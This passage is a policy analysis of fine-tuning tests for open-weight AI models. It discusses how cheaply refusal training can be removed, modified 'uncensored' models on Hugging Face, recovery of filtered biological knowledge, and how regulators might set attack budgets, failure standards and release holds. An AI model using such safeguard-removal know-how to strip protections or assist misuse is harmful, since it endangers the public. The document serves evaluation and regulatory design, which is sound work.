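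Biology-specific models raise a similar doubt. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Scale, a data and evaluation company, tested this precaution with SecureBio and others by examining the model before and after fine-tuning on viral sequences (*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, 2025). Scale reported that harmful knowledge may persist in the model and that common techniques can recover it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter, so the result can't show how much protection the filter provided.

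A developer who relies on filtering training data is making a claim about how hard it would be to teach the model what was left out. An evaluator can check that claim only by fine-tuning the model to try to teach it the missing material.

### How many people could carry out such an attack?

The main objection to fine-tuning tests is that they measure what OpenAI's best engineers could do, while most people who download a model lack their skill and computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but says highly motivated attackers remain a concern. Wallace and colleagues say that a novice probably could not have assembled some of the biology training material they used. A law that judged every model by its behaviour after a million-dollar attack might hold back models that are useful to millions of people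 because of the threat from a few attackers.

This objection is weak for the removal of refusals, because removing them is cheap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to compromise a model's safety training. The paper uses this result to argue against restricting open weights, since the attack also worked on a closed model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. But a company that runs such a service can screen the examples customers upload, which it can't do once it publishes the weights.

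Most users also don't have to remove the safeguards themselves, since others post modified copies. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) found 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. It also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used such models, and classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious. An earlier study of the use of these models in cybercrime, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), counted 11,598 such models, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. Most of the people downloading them may have harmless reasons, such as writing adult fiction or avoiding needless refusals, but the average user's skill is still a poor guide to who can get a model without safeguards.

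Some developers release models that hardly need fine-tuning to remove their refusals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that when the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks (dual-use means useful for both peaceful and harmful purposes).

There is also evidence that modified models cause serious harm. Casper and colleagues report that altered versions of open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Altering them did not require an exceptional budget. However, the example is limited evidence about weapons, where the user also needs materials and laboratory skill.

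The objection is stronger against tests that train a model to be better at something dangerous. A group that spent a million dollars improving a model's knowledge of pathogens would have good reason to keep the result to itself, so the number of capable groups does matter. Evaluators also have little reason to consider attackers who can afford to train a comparable model from scratch, since they gain little from downloading one. Tamirisa et al. and Wallace et al. both exclude such attackers.

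Even so, retraining a model is taking less skill because AI agents can do more of the work. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents ten hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip to improve small open-weight models. The agents generally did worse than the models' own developers, but one raised a small Google model to 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's official version. By August, *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) reported on 1,338 attempts in which agents reliably carried out the whole process, from preparing data to submitting a finished model, and improved on the starting model in every subject tested.

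Both studies covered harmless subjects, such as mathematics and coding, so neither shows that a novice could turn a leading model into a weapons adviser. But they do show that the difficulty of managing a training run is a poor long-term safeguard. Published weights stay available while the tools for altering them improve, so an attack that only a few laboratories can carry out on release day may be possible for many more people two years later.

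### When is it worth retraining the model?

The evidence for removing refusals before testing is strong. Several research groups have removed them from models made by different companies, with up to 120 billion parameters, and the models generally kept most of their abilities. A law that accepted a high refusal rate as proof of an open-weight model's safety would rely on a safeguard that people routinely remove.

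The value of training a model to be more dangerous is less certain. In OpenAI's biology work, most of the improvement came from removing the model's refusals and giving it a web browser. In hacking, the extra training made almost no difference. If a model has already had extensive general training, an evaluator might learn nearly as much from a version that never refuses and has good tools, and could do so sooner and much more cheaply. But this conclusion rests heavily on one model from 2025 and on tests that its developer designed.

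Fine-tuning is much more informative when a developer says that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. Representation rerouting seemed to work very well until Che and colleagues fine-tuned the model, which raised its score on the biology test by 40 points. Filtering the training data may hold up far better, but the published results vary with the subject, the thoroughness of the filter and the size of the attack. Evaluators therefore can't tell from a developer's description of its filter which result applies to a new model.

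A bad score after retraining shows what a safeguard was hiding, but it does not show that publication would cause a catastrophe, because most of these experiments used multiple-choice questions, hacking puzzles or willingness to comply as substitutes for real harm. To judge the marginal risk of a release, evaluators would also need to retrain the open-weight models already in circulation, which OpenAI did not do. Anyone can download those models, so one evaluator could retrain them once and use the results as a baseline for many later releases.

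## What fine-tuning test could a rule set, and what counts as failing?

If a law only required evaluators to fine-tune a model the way an attacker would, it would leave the hardest choices open. A student with one graphics card and a criminal group with a million dollars are both attackers, and a model could pass a test that imitates the student but fail one that imitates the group. The law, or the regulations made under it, has to describe the attacker, specify what resources the evaluator may use, and define what counts as failing.

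### What the rule has to specify

The wordings in the right-hand column are illustrations and do not come from any bill.

| What the rule must fix | Why it changes the result | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A trained group gets more out of a model than a novice | A non-state group that cannot train a comparable model itself |
| Computing | Longer training can restore or add more knowledge | Up to $1 million at current rental prices |
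| Data | A model can relearn only what the evaluator gives it | Anything public or for sale, plus whatever the developer filtered out |
| Expertise | Skilled staff choose better training methods | Five machine-learning engineers and two specialists in each risk area |
| Tools | A browser or a code debugger can raise scores sharply | Any tool a human expert would normally use for the task |
| Risk areas | A model may be weak in biology and strong in hacking | Chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber weapons |
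| Effort spent drawing out abilities | Better prompts and repeated attempts raise scores | Prompts refined on practice tasks, then ten attempts at each test task |
| Stopping point | An evaluator who stops early may miss an ability | When the money runs out, or three new methods in a row add less than a point each |

It makes sense to state the computing budget in dollars, because a budget fixed in chip-hours would fall below what an attacker could afford as rental prices drop. At $3 per chip per hour, $1 million buys about 330,000 chip-hours, and if the price halves it buys twice as many.

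A fine-tuning test needs a separate rule for classified information. A government evaluator who trained a model on weapons secrets could make it more dangerous than any outsider could, and the test would then measure the value of the secrets more than the danger of the model. Evaluators can use secrets to write the test questions and grade the answers, but they should train the model only on material that the assumed attacker could get.

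The stopping point also affects how reliable the score is. If an evaluator fine-tunes a model 20 times and reports the best result, some of that result is luck. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) suggests developing methods on one set of tasks and measuring the model on a separate set. A rule could require this and let the evaluator use the second set only once.

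### Fixed budgets and case-by-case budgets

With a fixed budget, every model faces the same attack. Developers know what to expect, regulators can compare results from different laboratories, and a lenient evaluator can't quietly run a weaker test. But a budget of, say, a million dollars might be far more than a small model needs and too little for a very large one, since the cost of each training step rises with the number of parameters. A developer could also design safeguards to survive the specific attack described in the regulations.

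An evaluator who sets the budget for each model can avoid these problems. For example, the evaluator could spend more when a developer claims to have filtered out dangerous knowledge, and less when a quick test shows that the model performs very poorly on the subject. But the evaluator's choice of budget may decide the result. Hossain and colleagues showed how much the strength of an attack can change how effective a defence appears, and an evaluator who wants repeat business from a developer has a reason to choose a weak attack.

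A legal minimum that evaluators can exceed would probably work best. The regulator would publish a basic attack that every evaluator must run, review it each year, and let evaluators go further if they give written reasons. To save money, the evaluator could run cheap tests first. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends moving to costlier and more precise tests when the early ones are inconclusive or point to a risk. A cheap test can justify stopping only if the model does badly, without refusing, on tasks clearly easier than the dangerous ones.

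The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, defines "non-state external threats" as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have major hacking infrastructure but start with no access to the target. The Code uses this definition to set how well companies must protect their weights from theft. It doesn't set a budget for fine-tuning tests, but it shows that a rule can specify people, time, money and equipment in a few lines. The €1 million limit is also close to the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss.

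FRONTIER's July text has no equivalent, so two licensed IVOs could propose methods based on very different attackers. But under the U.S. House text, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must set "minimum requirements for assessments" and could include a basic attack in them without a new law.

### What NIST and the EU ask for now

Neither NIST's guidance nor the EU Code flatly requires a developer to fine-tune a model before release, though both point that way.

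NIST's guidance is voluntary and still a draft. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* records that consultation on the second draft closed in March 2025 and lists no final version. Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), updated in March 2026, still treats the second draft as the latest.

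The draft advises developers to get the best performance they can from a model through prompting, added software, fine-tuning or other means. If an attacker could spend more than the evaluator did, it says the developer should allow for the gap when interpreting the result. The draft also suggests ways to narrow the gap, such as giving testers extra access to the model or splitting a hard task into easier parts. It recommends considering every level of access an attacker might have, up to the model's parameters, and testing the model with and without safeguards.

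For chemical and biological risks, the draft separates governments from three kinds of non-state attacker: an organised violent group with some money, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. It lists fine-tuning on private data as an ability to consider. But it sets no budget for any of these attackers, so a regulator would have to set one for each.

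In August 2026, the European Commission's official web page for the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, still offered the July 2025 text. An appendix to the Code, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires signatories to draw out a model's abilities with methods that match what likely misusers could do, and gives fine-tuning as an example. A signatory could argue that careful prompting was enough, but that would be hard to defend for a model that any misuser can download and retrain.

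Other parts of the Code weaken that argument further. Its definition of a model generally includes versions with few or no safeguards. The Code requires safeguards to be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to release the model. Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office a comparison of the model's risks with safeguards in place and with its abilities fully drawn out. In practice, that means reporting results much like the before-and-after scores in OpenAI's gpt-oss tests.

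### Three standards for failing

An absolute threshold sets a level of capability that no published model may exceed, whatever else is available. The EU Code works partly like this, requiring signatories to define measurable levels of capability for each major risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. However, each company chooses its own levels, so a mandate would need a regulator to set them.

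A test score is hard to connect to real danger. According to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, some tests resemble real misuse closely enough to support a conclusion about absolute risk. For example, a test might have novices use a model to troubleshoot the kind of laboratory work a weapon would require. Puzzles and question sets are better suited to comparing models. An absolute threshold based on a multiple-choice test would therefore look precise but show little about what an attacker could do.

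A marginal-risk standard measures how much danger a release adds. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the notice that accompanied the second draft, lists a stronger emphasis on marginal risk among the draft's main changes. In the draft's simple hacking example, a model automates a task that takes 20% of an attack's time, so attackers can do five attacks in the time of four, and the harm from such attacks rises by 25%. If a published model already automates that task just as well, the new one adds no harm. The draft warns that real effects are unlikely to be this simple, because extra targets may be harder to break into or quicker attacks may draw in more criminals.

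Comparing a new model with a public one can also reduce the need for expensive laboratory studies. If researchers have already measured how much the public model helps novices in a laboratory, an evaluator can give both models the same set of questions. A much lower score for the new model is evidence that it would help novices less. An absolute threshold might require a new laboratory study for each leading model.

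The third standard weighs benefits against risks, as FRONTIER does with its "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives text counts a risk as catastrophic only if the model would materially contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. For weapons, the model's help must also be "not publicly available".

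The bill excludes the risk from information that people can already find, in substantially similar form, "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data. The exclusion covers a method that a model repeats from a published textbook, but not one whose only other source is a rival's chatbot. A developer might still argue that help from a model anyone can download is "publicly available" and so falls outside the definition. The drafters could settle this by saying whether other models count as public sources.

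The exclusion also covers only information. A model that finds the right textbook, corrects a user's mistakes and adapts the method to the available equipment provides more than the book does. Evaluators can measure that difference with an uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model and a control group attempts it without. The legal standard determines what the control group may use. Under FRONTIER's exclusion, the control group would have books and websites but no AI model. Under a marginal-risk standard, it would also have the best open-weight models already available, so the same new model would probably appear less dangerous.

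### The same scores under each standard

The choice of standard can decide whether a model passes, as an invented example shows. An evaluator gives an open-weight model called Heron 200 laboratory troubleshooting tasks. The version its developer plans to release solves 24 (12%), mainly because it refuses the rest. After fine-tuning, Heron solves 112 (56%). Egret, the best open-weight model already available, solves 20% as published and 54% after the same fine-tuning.

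The absolute standard in this example sets a limit of 50%. The marginal standard allows a new model to score up to five percentage points higher than the best public model.

| Standard | Heron as published (12%) | Heron after fine-tuning (56%) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute: no more than 50% | Pass | Fail |
| Marginal: no more than five points above Egret after the same treatment | Pass | Pass |
| Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The score cannot settle it | The score cannot settle it |

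Heron fails the absolute standard because its fine-tuned score exceeds the limit, but it passes the marginal standard because that score is only two points above Egret's. If the limit were 60% and Egret reached only 40% after fine-tuning, Heron would instead pass the absolute standard and fail the marginal one. The evaluator must also give both models the same fine-tuning. Comparing the fine-tuned Heron with the published Egret would show a gap of 36 points, nearly all of it due to the fine-tuning.

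To apply the third standard, officials need estimates that the test doesn't provide. Suppose they value Heron's benefits at $200 million and the harm from a catastrophe at $50 billion. The benefits outweigh the expected harm if publishing the model creates less than a 0.4% chance of that catastrophe. A score of 56% can't show whether the chance is 0.01% or 1%, and experts could reasonably defend either. Weighing benefits is the only one of the three standards that accounts for what society loses when a useful model is withheld, but evaluators can measure less under it than under the other two, and developers have more to dispute.

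### What a confidence interval changes

Heron's score would have been slightly different on another 200 tasks of the same kind. The standard error, which measures this variation, is the square root of 0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 200, or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval, which should contain the true score in 95% of such tests, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of Heron's score, from about 49% to 63%. The evaluator therefore can't rule out a true score below the 50% limit.

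A rule has to specify whether that doubt counts for or against a model. The next table uses two more invented models, a dangerous one with a true score of 55% and an acceptable one with a true score of 45%. A false clearance means passing the dangerous model, and a false failure means failing the acceptable one.

| Rule for a 50% limit | Tasks | Chance of false clearance | Chance of false failure |
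|---|---|---|---|
| Fail if the measured score is above 50% | 200 | About 8% | About 8% |
| Fail only if the whole interval is above 50% | 200 | About 69% | Under 0.1% |
| Clear only if the whole interval is below 50% | 200 | Under 0.1% | About 69% |
| Clear only if the whole interval is below 50% | 800 | Under 0.1% | About 19% |

The dangerous model will usually get through if the regulator must prove that it is over the limit. If the developer must instead prove that a model is under the limit, the acceptable model will usually fail, though a longer test makes this much less likely. There is good reason to put the burden on the developer when weights are open, because a false clearance is permanent, while a larger test can correct a false failure. The U.S. AI Safety Institute likewise advises caution when results on chemical and biological risks conflict, and suggests steps to avoid wrongly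 concluding that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

Testing more risk areas makes a false failure more likely. If an acceptable model has an 8% chance of failing by bad luck in each of five areas, and the results are independent, it has about a 34% chance of failing at least one. A rule that treats one failure as decisive should therefore require a repeat test with new tasks before the result is final.

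Marginal comparisons need even more tasks because both scores are uncertain. The 95% interval for the two-point gap between Heron and Egret runs from Egret scoring about eight points higher to Heron scoring about 12 points higher. The evaluator would need roughly 2,100 tasks per model to show that a gap of this size is under the five-point allowance. Giving both models the same tasks and comparing their results task by task could reduce that number, but a short test would still be poor evidence that a release adds almost no risk.

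A confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. It doesn't include the chance that an attacker will find a better training method next year, and adding more tasks wouldn't change that. The European Commission's Code therefore requires a safety margin that accounts for weak testing, later improvements in capability and the failure of safeguards. For example, if a regulator expects attackers to gain ten percentage points after release, it could set the evaluator's limit at 40% to keep actual performance below 50%. There is little evidence for how large the margin should be. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges that evaluators can't reproduce all the experimenting that follows a release and still need better ways to estimate its effect.

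### Does a marginal-risk standard loosen with every release?

Critics of marginal risk object that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the best public model scores 30% and the rule allows a five-point increase. Six releases that each use the full allowance would raise the public level to 60%, although no evaluator would have seen an increase of more than five points. A single release could have the same effect if a foreign developer outside the law's reach published a model that scored 60%. The limit for everyone else would immediately rise from 35% to 65%.

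Defenders reply that barring a model protects nobody if people can already download an equally capable one. Attackers would use the other model, while the ban would hurt honest users and the barred developer. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, supports this approach by citing a report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US Commerce Department agency. The agency warned against making restrictions on open-weight models "unduly stricter" than those on alternatives with a similar balance of benefits and risks.

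That reply is persuasive when two models are equivalent, but it doesn't justify the five-point allowance, because a model that scores five points higher adds something. Models with equal scores can also differ in ways that matter to an attacker. For example, one that runs on a laptop is easier to misuse than one that needs a rack of servers. The public model may also have scored lower because the evaluator spent less effort on it.

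Regulators could stop the gradual drift by measuring every new model against a baseline from a fixed date, so that small increases add up and eventually reach the limit. But once a powerful model is released abroad, the old baseline would no longer match what attackers can get.

The EU Code deals with the problem by limiting which reference models a signatory can use to claim the exemption from outside evaluation for similarly safe models. The reference model must either have gone on the market before the Code's publication or have passed a full risk assessment, and the signatory must know enough about it to make the comparison. The signatory also can't use a model it has reason to believe poses an unacceptable risk. A dangerous foreign release would therefore not lower the standard. The Code allows minor gains over the reference model if they don't materially increase the risk, so the standard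 could still drift somewhat.

For theft, the Code uses a much looser comparison. It exempts a model from the security duties if even one downloadable model is more capable, whether or not that other model is safe. The looser rule is reasonable for theft because a thief gains little from stealing a model weaker than one that is already free.

A mandate could combine an absolute limit with a narrow exception. A model over the limit could still pass if the evaluator showed that it had no meaningful ability beyond that of a public model that was just as easy to obtain, run and retrain. This would avoid pointless bans without giving every new model a five-point allowance. Heron would fail at first, because 200 tasks are too few to show that it adds nothing beyond Egret, but its developer could ask for a larger test.

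## Should an adverse finding advise, delay or bar release?

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model is too dangerous to release. If the finding is only advisory, the developer can publish the weights anyway. If it delays release, the developer has to wait for a set period while someone repeats the test, fixes the model or goes to court. If it bars release, the developer can't publish until an authority lifts the bar, usually because the developer has changed the model. A delay can turn into a bar, since a 90-day order that officials may renew without limit could last for years.

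For open weights, the best rule is probably a short automatic hold after an adverse finding, which the government could extend only by persuading a court. If findings are only advisory, the state gives up its last chance to act. A requirement for prior approval lets officials block a harmless model by doing nothing, and of the three options it is the most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge in the US.

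### From advice to prior approval

| Proposal | What an adverse finding could lead to | Who decides | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Government advice | Developer | Developer can publish |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | An injunction, if an attorney general seeks one | Court | Developer can publish |
| Anthropic's leaked draft bill | A court order, if the Commerce Department seeks one | Court | Developer can publish |
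| FRONTIER Act, July text | An emergency order, if the risk is imminent | Secretary of Commerce, with later court review | Developer can publish |
| Anthropic's published framework | Government blocks or deters release | Government | Depends on the legal text |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The Secretary blocks release | Secretary of Commerce | Summaries do not specify |
| MONITOR Act | Refusal of approval | New Commerce Department regulator | Developer must wait, unless the bill sets a deadline |

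The July FRONTIER text allows attorneys general to seek injunctions, but only to make developers comply with duties such as publishing a safety framework or giving an IVO access. An attorney general could not use an injunction to stop a dangerous release by a developer that had met all those duties.

Anthropic has proposed a strong power to block releases in its published framework, and a much weaker one in a draft bill that it circulated to lawmakers and that Politico published on October 16. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the bill would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer,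 users and the public.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of allowing the release. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, later said the company would revise the part of the draft that overrides state laws, and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

Senate negotiators have discussed the reverse arrangement, in which government could block a model it judged unsafe and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report from September that the negotiators had not settled how much power government should have. When the weights are due out within days, the side that needs a court order loses if the court is slow.

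Any power to bar a release also needs a standard that models must meet. In the letter that ARI published, the coalition asks Congress to have government set binding standards because it does not trust AI companies to write their own. The SAFE draft would do this, but the revised FRONTIER Act would not. Without a binding standard, officials would have to argue from scratch in each case that a model was too dangerous to release.

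### How Washington held back closed models in 2026

The US government has already delayed access to models without any of these bills. President Trump's June 2 executive order on AI stated that the relevant section did not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Fable offline and also covered Anthropic's Mythos model.

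OpenAI then launched GPT-5.6 on June 26 for only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to start this way. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad release. The wider public waited at least 12 days for GPT-5.6, while Fable users had lost access for 19 days.

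The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps, together with the unpublished August framework, amount to licensing. The Democratic-leaning think tank says a scheme is voluntary "in name only" when government punishes companies that refuse its requests. OpenAI changed its launch at the government's request and expanded it after approval, which supports that description of the practical effect. The evidence about OpenAI's motives is weaker. The think tank infers that Anthropic's treatment put pressure on OpenAI, but it cites no explicit threat and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

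Its complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, because under an unpublished framework a developer can't tell what standard it has to meet and outsiders can't check whether officials treat companies equally. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that lets only one political party have early access to a new model before an election. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on AI models, including open-weight ones, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

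The export controls worked in June because Anthropic could still switch Fable off. If Fable had been an open-weight model, officials would have had to act before its weights were published. After that, the Commerce Department might not even have had the same legal power, because US export rules have traditionally exempted software that anyone can download freely.

### FRONTIER's timetable, day by day

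Under the July text from the U.S. House, an ordinary adverse finding mostly leads to more reports. If an IVO finds a serious weakness, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do about it. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The developer must report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 30 days of receiving the original assessment.

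The bill would fine a developer for skipping these steps but not for rejecting the IVO's advice, although the Commerce Department's rules could make some fixes mandatory. If the weights were scheduled for release in ten days, the developer could publish them before its first reply to the IVO was due.

A faster procedure begins if the IVO concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The table shows a case where the IVO reaches that conclusion on day 0 and the developer plans to publish on day 10. The Secretary of Commerce has no deadline for acting on a referral, so the five days used here are an assumption.

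| Step | Limit in the July text | Latest day in the example |
|---|---|---|
| IVO refers the case to the Secretary | 72 hours after its conclusion | 3 |
| Secretary serves a provisional order | None | 8 (assumed) |
| Developer asks for a hearing | 10 days after the order | 18 |
| Secretary holds the hearing and decides | 30 days after the request | 48 |
| Provisional order lapses | 45 days after the order, or sooner | 53 |
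| Final order lapses, unless renewed | 90 days after the Secretary issues it | 143 |

The order arrives two days before the planned release, but the developer could publish before receiving it, because the July text doesn't bar release while a referral is pending. The bill also requires the Secretary to warn the developer before serving a provisional order and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. A developer that disagreed with the IVO could publish the weights the afternoon it was warned. The Secretary may skip the warning by explaining in writing that the risk is too imminent to allow it, and would nearly always have good reason to do so when the weights are open.

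The penalties do not close this gap, because they apply only once there is an order to break. A company that breaks an emergency order faces a fine of up to $10 million for each day of the violation, and a person who wilfully breaks one could go to prison for up to ten years. But a developer that publishes on day 7 does not violate an order that arrives on day 8 unless it continues to distribute the files.

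A provisional order can rest on a preliminary judgement, without a technical assessment. To make it final, the Secretary needs a full written finding. If the department has published relevant test methods, the Secretary must also include an assessment that uses them. Officials could publish a standard fine-tuning test, so developers would know in advance what kind of evidence might stop a release. The Secretary may choose an officer to conduct the hearing, where the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

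The government could easily lose a good case by running out of time. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force, and can't issue a second provisional order unless the facts have changed materially. If the developer asks for a hearing on the last permitted day and the decision takes the full 30 days, the Secretary has five days left to issue the final order. If the Secretary misses that deadline, the developer is free to publish.

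The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", but it is also unclear when the danger from a published model meets that definition. A developer could argue that a model which might help someone build a weapon in two years poses no impending risk. Officials could reply that "impending" applies to the risk, not the attack, and that the risk begins on the day of publication. The officials' reading makes more sense for open weights, because officials can do little about the danger after publication. The drafters could remove the doubt by stating that an irreversible release of a dangerous model counts as an imminent risk.

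Emergency orders can apply to any frontier developer, but only very large ones must have an IVO. The Secretary could therefore stop a smaller company from publishing a frontier model, but would need to find the evidence some other way.

The July text would also have changed the law behind the June halts by making emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Commerce Department imposed export controls for that reason, the developer could ask a court to declare them unenforceable. Officials might still try to justify the controls on another ground, such as keeping American technology from a foreign rival.

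Representative Trahan released a summary of the revised bill on November 19 and promised the full text later, Targeted News Service reports. Hashim and colleagues confirm that the revision would still let the government block dangerous models, but they do not give its deadlines. The timetable above comes from the July text, and Trahan may have changed it since.

### What an order can do after publication

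People download gpt-oss-120b about 100,000 times a day. At that rate, an order that took effect three days after a model's publication would come after about 300,000 downloads. Many would be repeat downloads by the same people or by automated systems. But a single malicious user with a copy could cause harm, and anyone with a copy could repost the files.

If officials act a week late against a closed model, the misuse ends when the developer switches the model off, but misuse of an open-weight model can continue for as long as the model remains useful.

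The July FRONTIER text extends emergency orders to modified versions of a model, including fine-tuned, compressed and merged ones. But an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. Someone who downloaded the weights before the order and retrains them at home is unlikely to be among them. A hosting site might count as acting with the developer if it kept offering the developer's official copy, but probably not if it had posted its own.

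The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A developer can comply by deleting its own files and asking others to do the same, but it can't make people who already have copies delete them.

### What each mistake costs

Someone has to choose between releasing a model, barring it and waiting for more tests, often when the evidence is unclear. A simple calculation helps to compare the three. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous and *H* the harm from publishing it if it is, after subtracting its benefits. *L* is what society loses if an acceptable model never comes out. *D* is what society loses if an acceptable model comes out late. Further testing would miss a dangerous model with probability *m* and wrongly fail an acceptable one with probability *f*. The expected costs are:

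- Release now: *p* × *H*
- Bar: (1 − *p*) × *L*
- Wait: *p* × *m* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × (*D* + *f* × *L*)

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 2% chance the model is dangerous. Publishing a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of harm, permanently barring an acceptable one would cost $300 million, and a four-week delay for extra tests would cost $20 million. The tests would miss 10% of dangerous models and wrongly fail 5% of acceptable ones. For a closed model, suppose the figures are the same, except that the developer would notice the misuse and withdraw the model after 5% of the harm, or $500 million.

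| Decision | Expected cost with open weights | Expected cost with a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | $200 million | $10 million |
| Bar | $294 million | $294 million |
| Wait four weeks for more tests | $54 million | $35 million |

With these numbers, the same evidence justifies releasing the closed model immediately and holding the open one for more tests. The difference comes entirely from the assumption that the developer can limit the harm by withdrawing the closed model. If thieves had already copied its weights, or nobody noticed the misuse, the closed model would lose this advantage.

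For the open-weight model, waiting has the lowest expected loss when the chance of danger is between about 0.4% and 21%. Below that range it is better to publish at once, and above it to bar the model without further tests. A law that let officials choose only between clearance and a permanent bar would therefore force a bad choice in many uncertain cases. The expected loss from a bar is smaller than the table shows if the developer can repair the model and apply again, because a mistaken refusal then delays the release instead of preventing it.

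The result depends heavily on the estimate of harm. If publishing the dangerous model would cause $1 billion of harm instead of $10 billion, releasing it immediately would have an expected cost of $20 million and waiting would cost $36 million. If an equally capable model were already public, the added harm might be close to zero and the delay would achieve very little. Nobody can measure these quantities accurately, so officials can't decide real cases by this calculation alone. But using it requires them to state which assumptions justify a delay, and the developer can then dispute those assumptions.

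### The free-speech objection

Any US law that stops people from publishing weights will probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint.

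Critics of controls on weights can draw on a 1990s dispute over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program online, but US export rules required a licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the program's source code, the text that programmers write and read, was expression. The panel held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline for a decision and did not provide for court review. The ruling is not binding today, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before they did.

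Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case so he could post encryption programs on a course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts should consider what code can do when they judge the government's reasons for regulating it. That ruling still binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

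A developer could argue that publishing weights, like publishing Bernstein's code, shares research that other scientists study and build on. One reply is that people can't read billions of numbers the way programmers read source code, and that a training process, not a person, produced those numbers. The *Bernstein* panel stressed that its ruling did not cover all software. It left open the status of object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, and weights seem closer to object code than to source code.

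The First Amendment may protect model weights. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, the Second Circuit held that a program does not lose protection merely because a computer carries out its instructions. But the court upheld an order against posting the program, because the law targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. Supporters of pre-release testing could accept that weights are speech and rely on the second part of the ruling. They would have to show that a restriction on release serves an important public interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. A temporary hold on one model that has failed a weapons test would be easier to defend than a permanent ban on a whole class of models.

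Function is easier to separate from expression in hacking than in biology. A model connected to suitable tools can break into a computer by itself, but it would help with a biological weapon largely by giving someone information, so a court might treat a bar on releasing the model as a restriction on that information. The Supreme Court considered a related problem in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which concerned a ban on giving terrorist groups expert advice and training. It reviewed the ban more strictly because the conduct consisted of communication, but still upheld it.

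Courts have occasionally accepted a prior restraint when the possible harm was extreme. In 1979, a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The judge reasoned that wrongly restricting the magazine's rights would be less serious than wrongly allowing publication, which could contribute to nuclear war. The government dropped the case after others published similar information. The case helps the argument for barring the release of dangerous weights only if officials can show a comparably serious danger. It also shows that a restraint quickly becomes pointless once the same material is available elsewhere.

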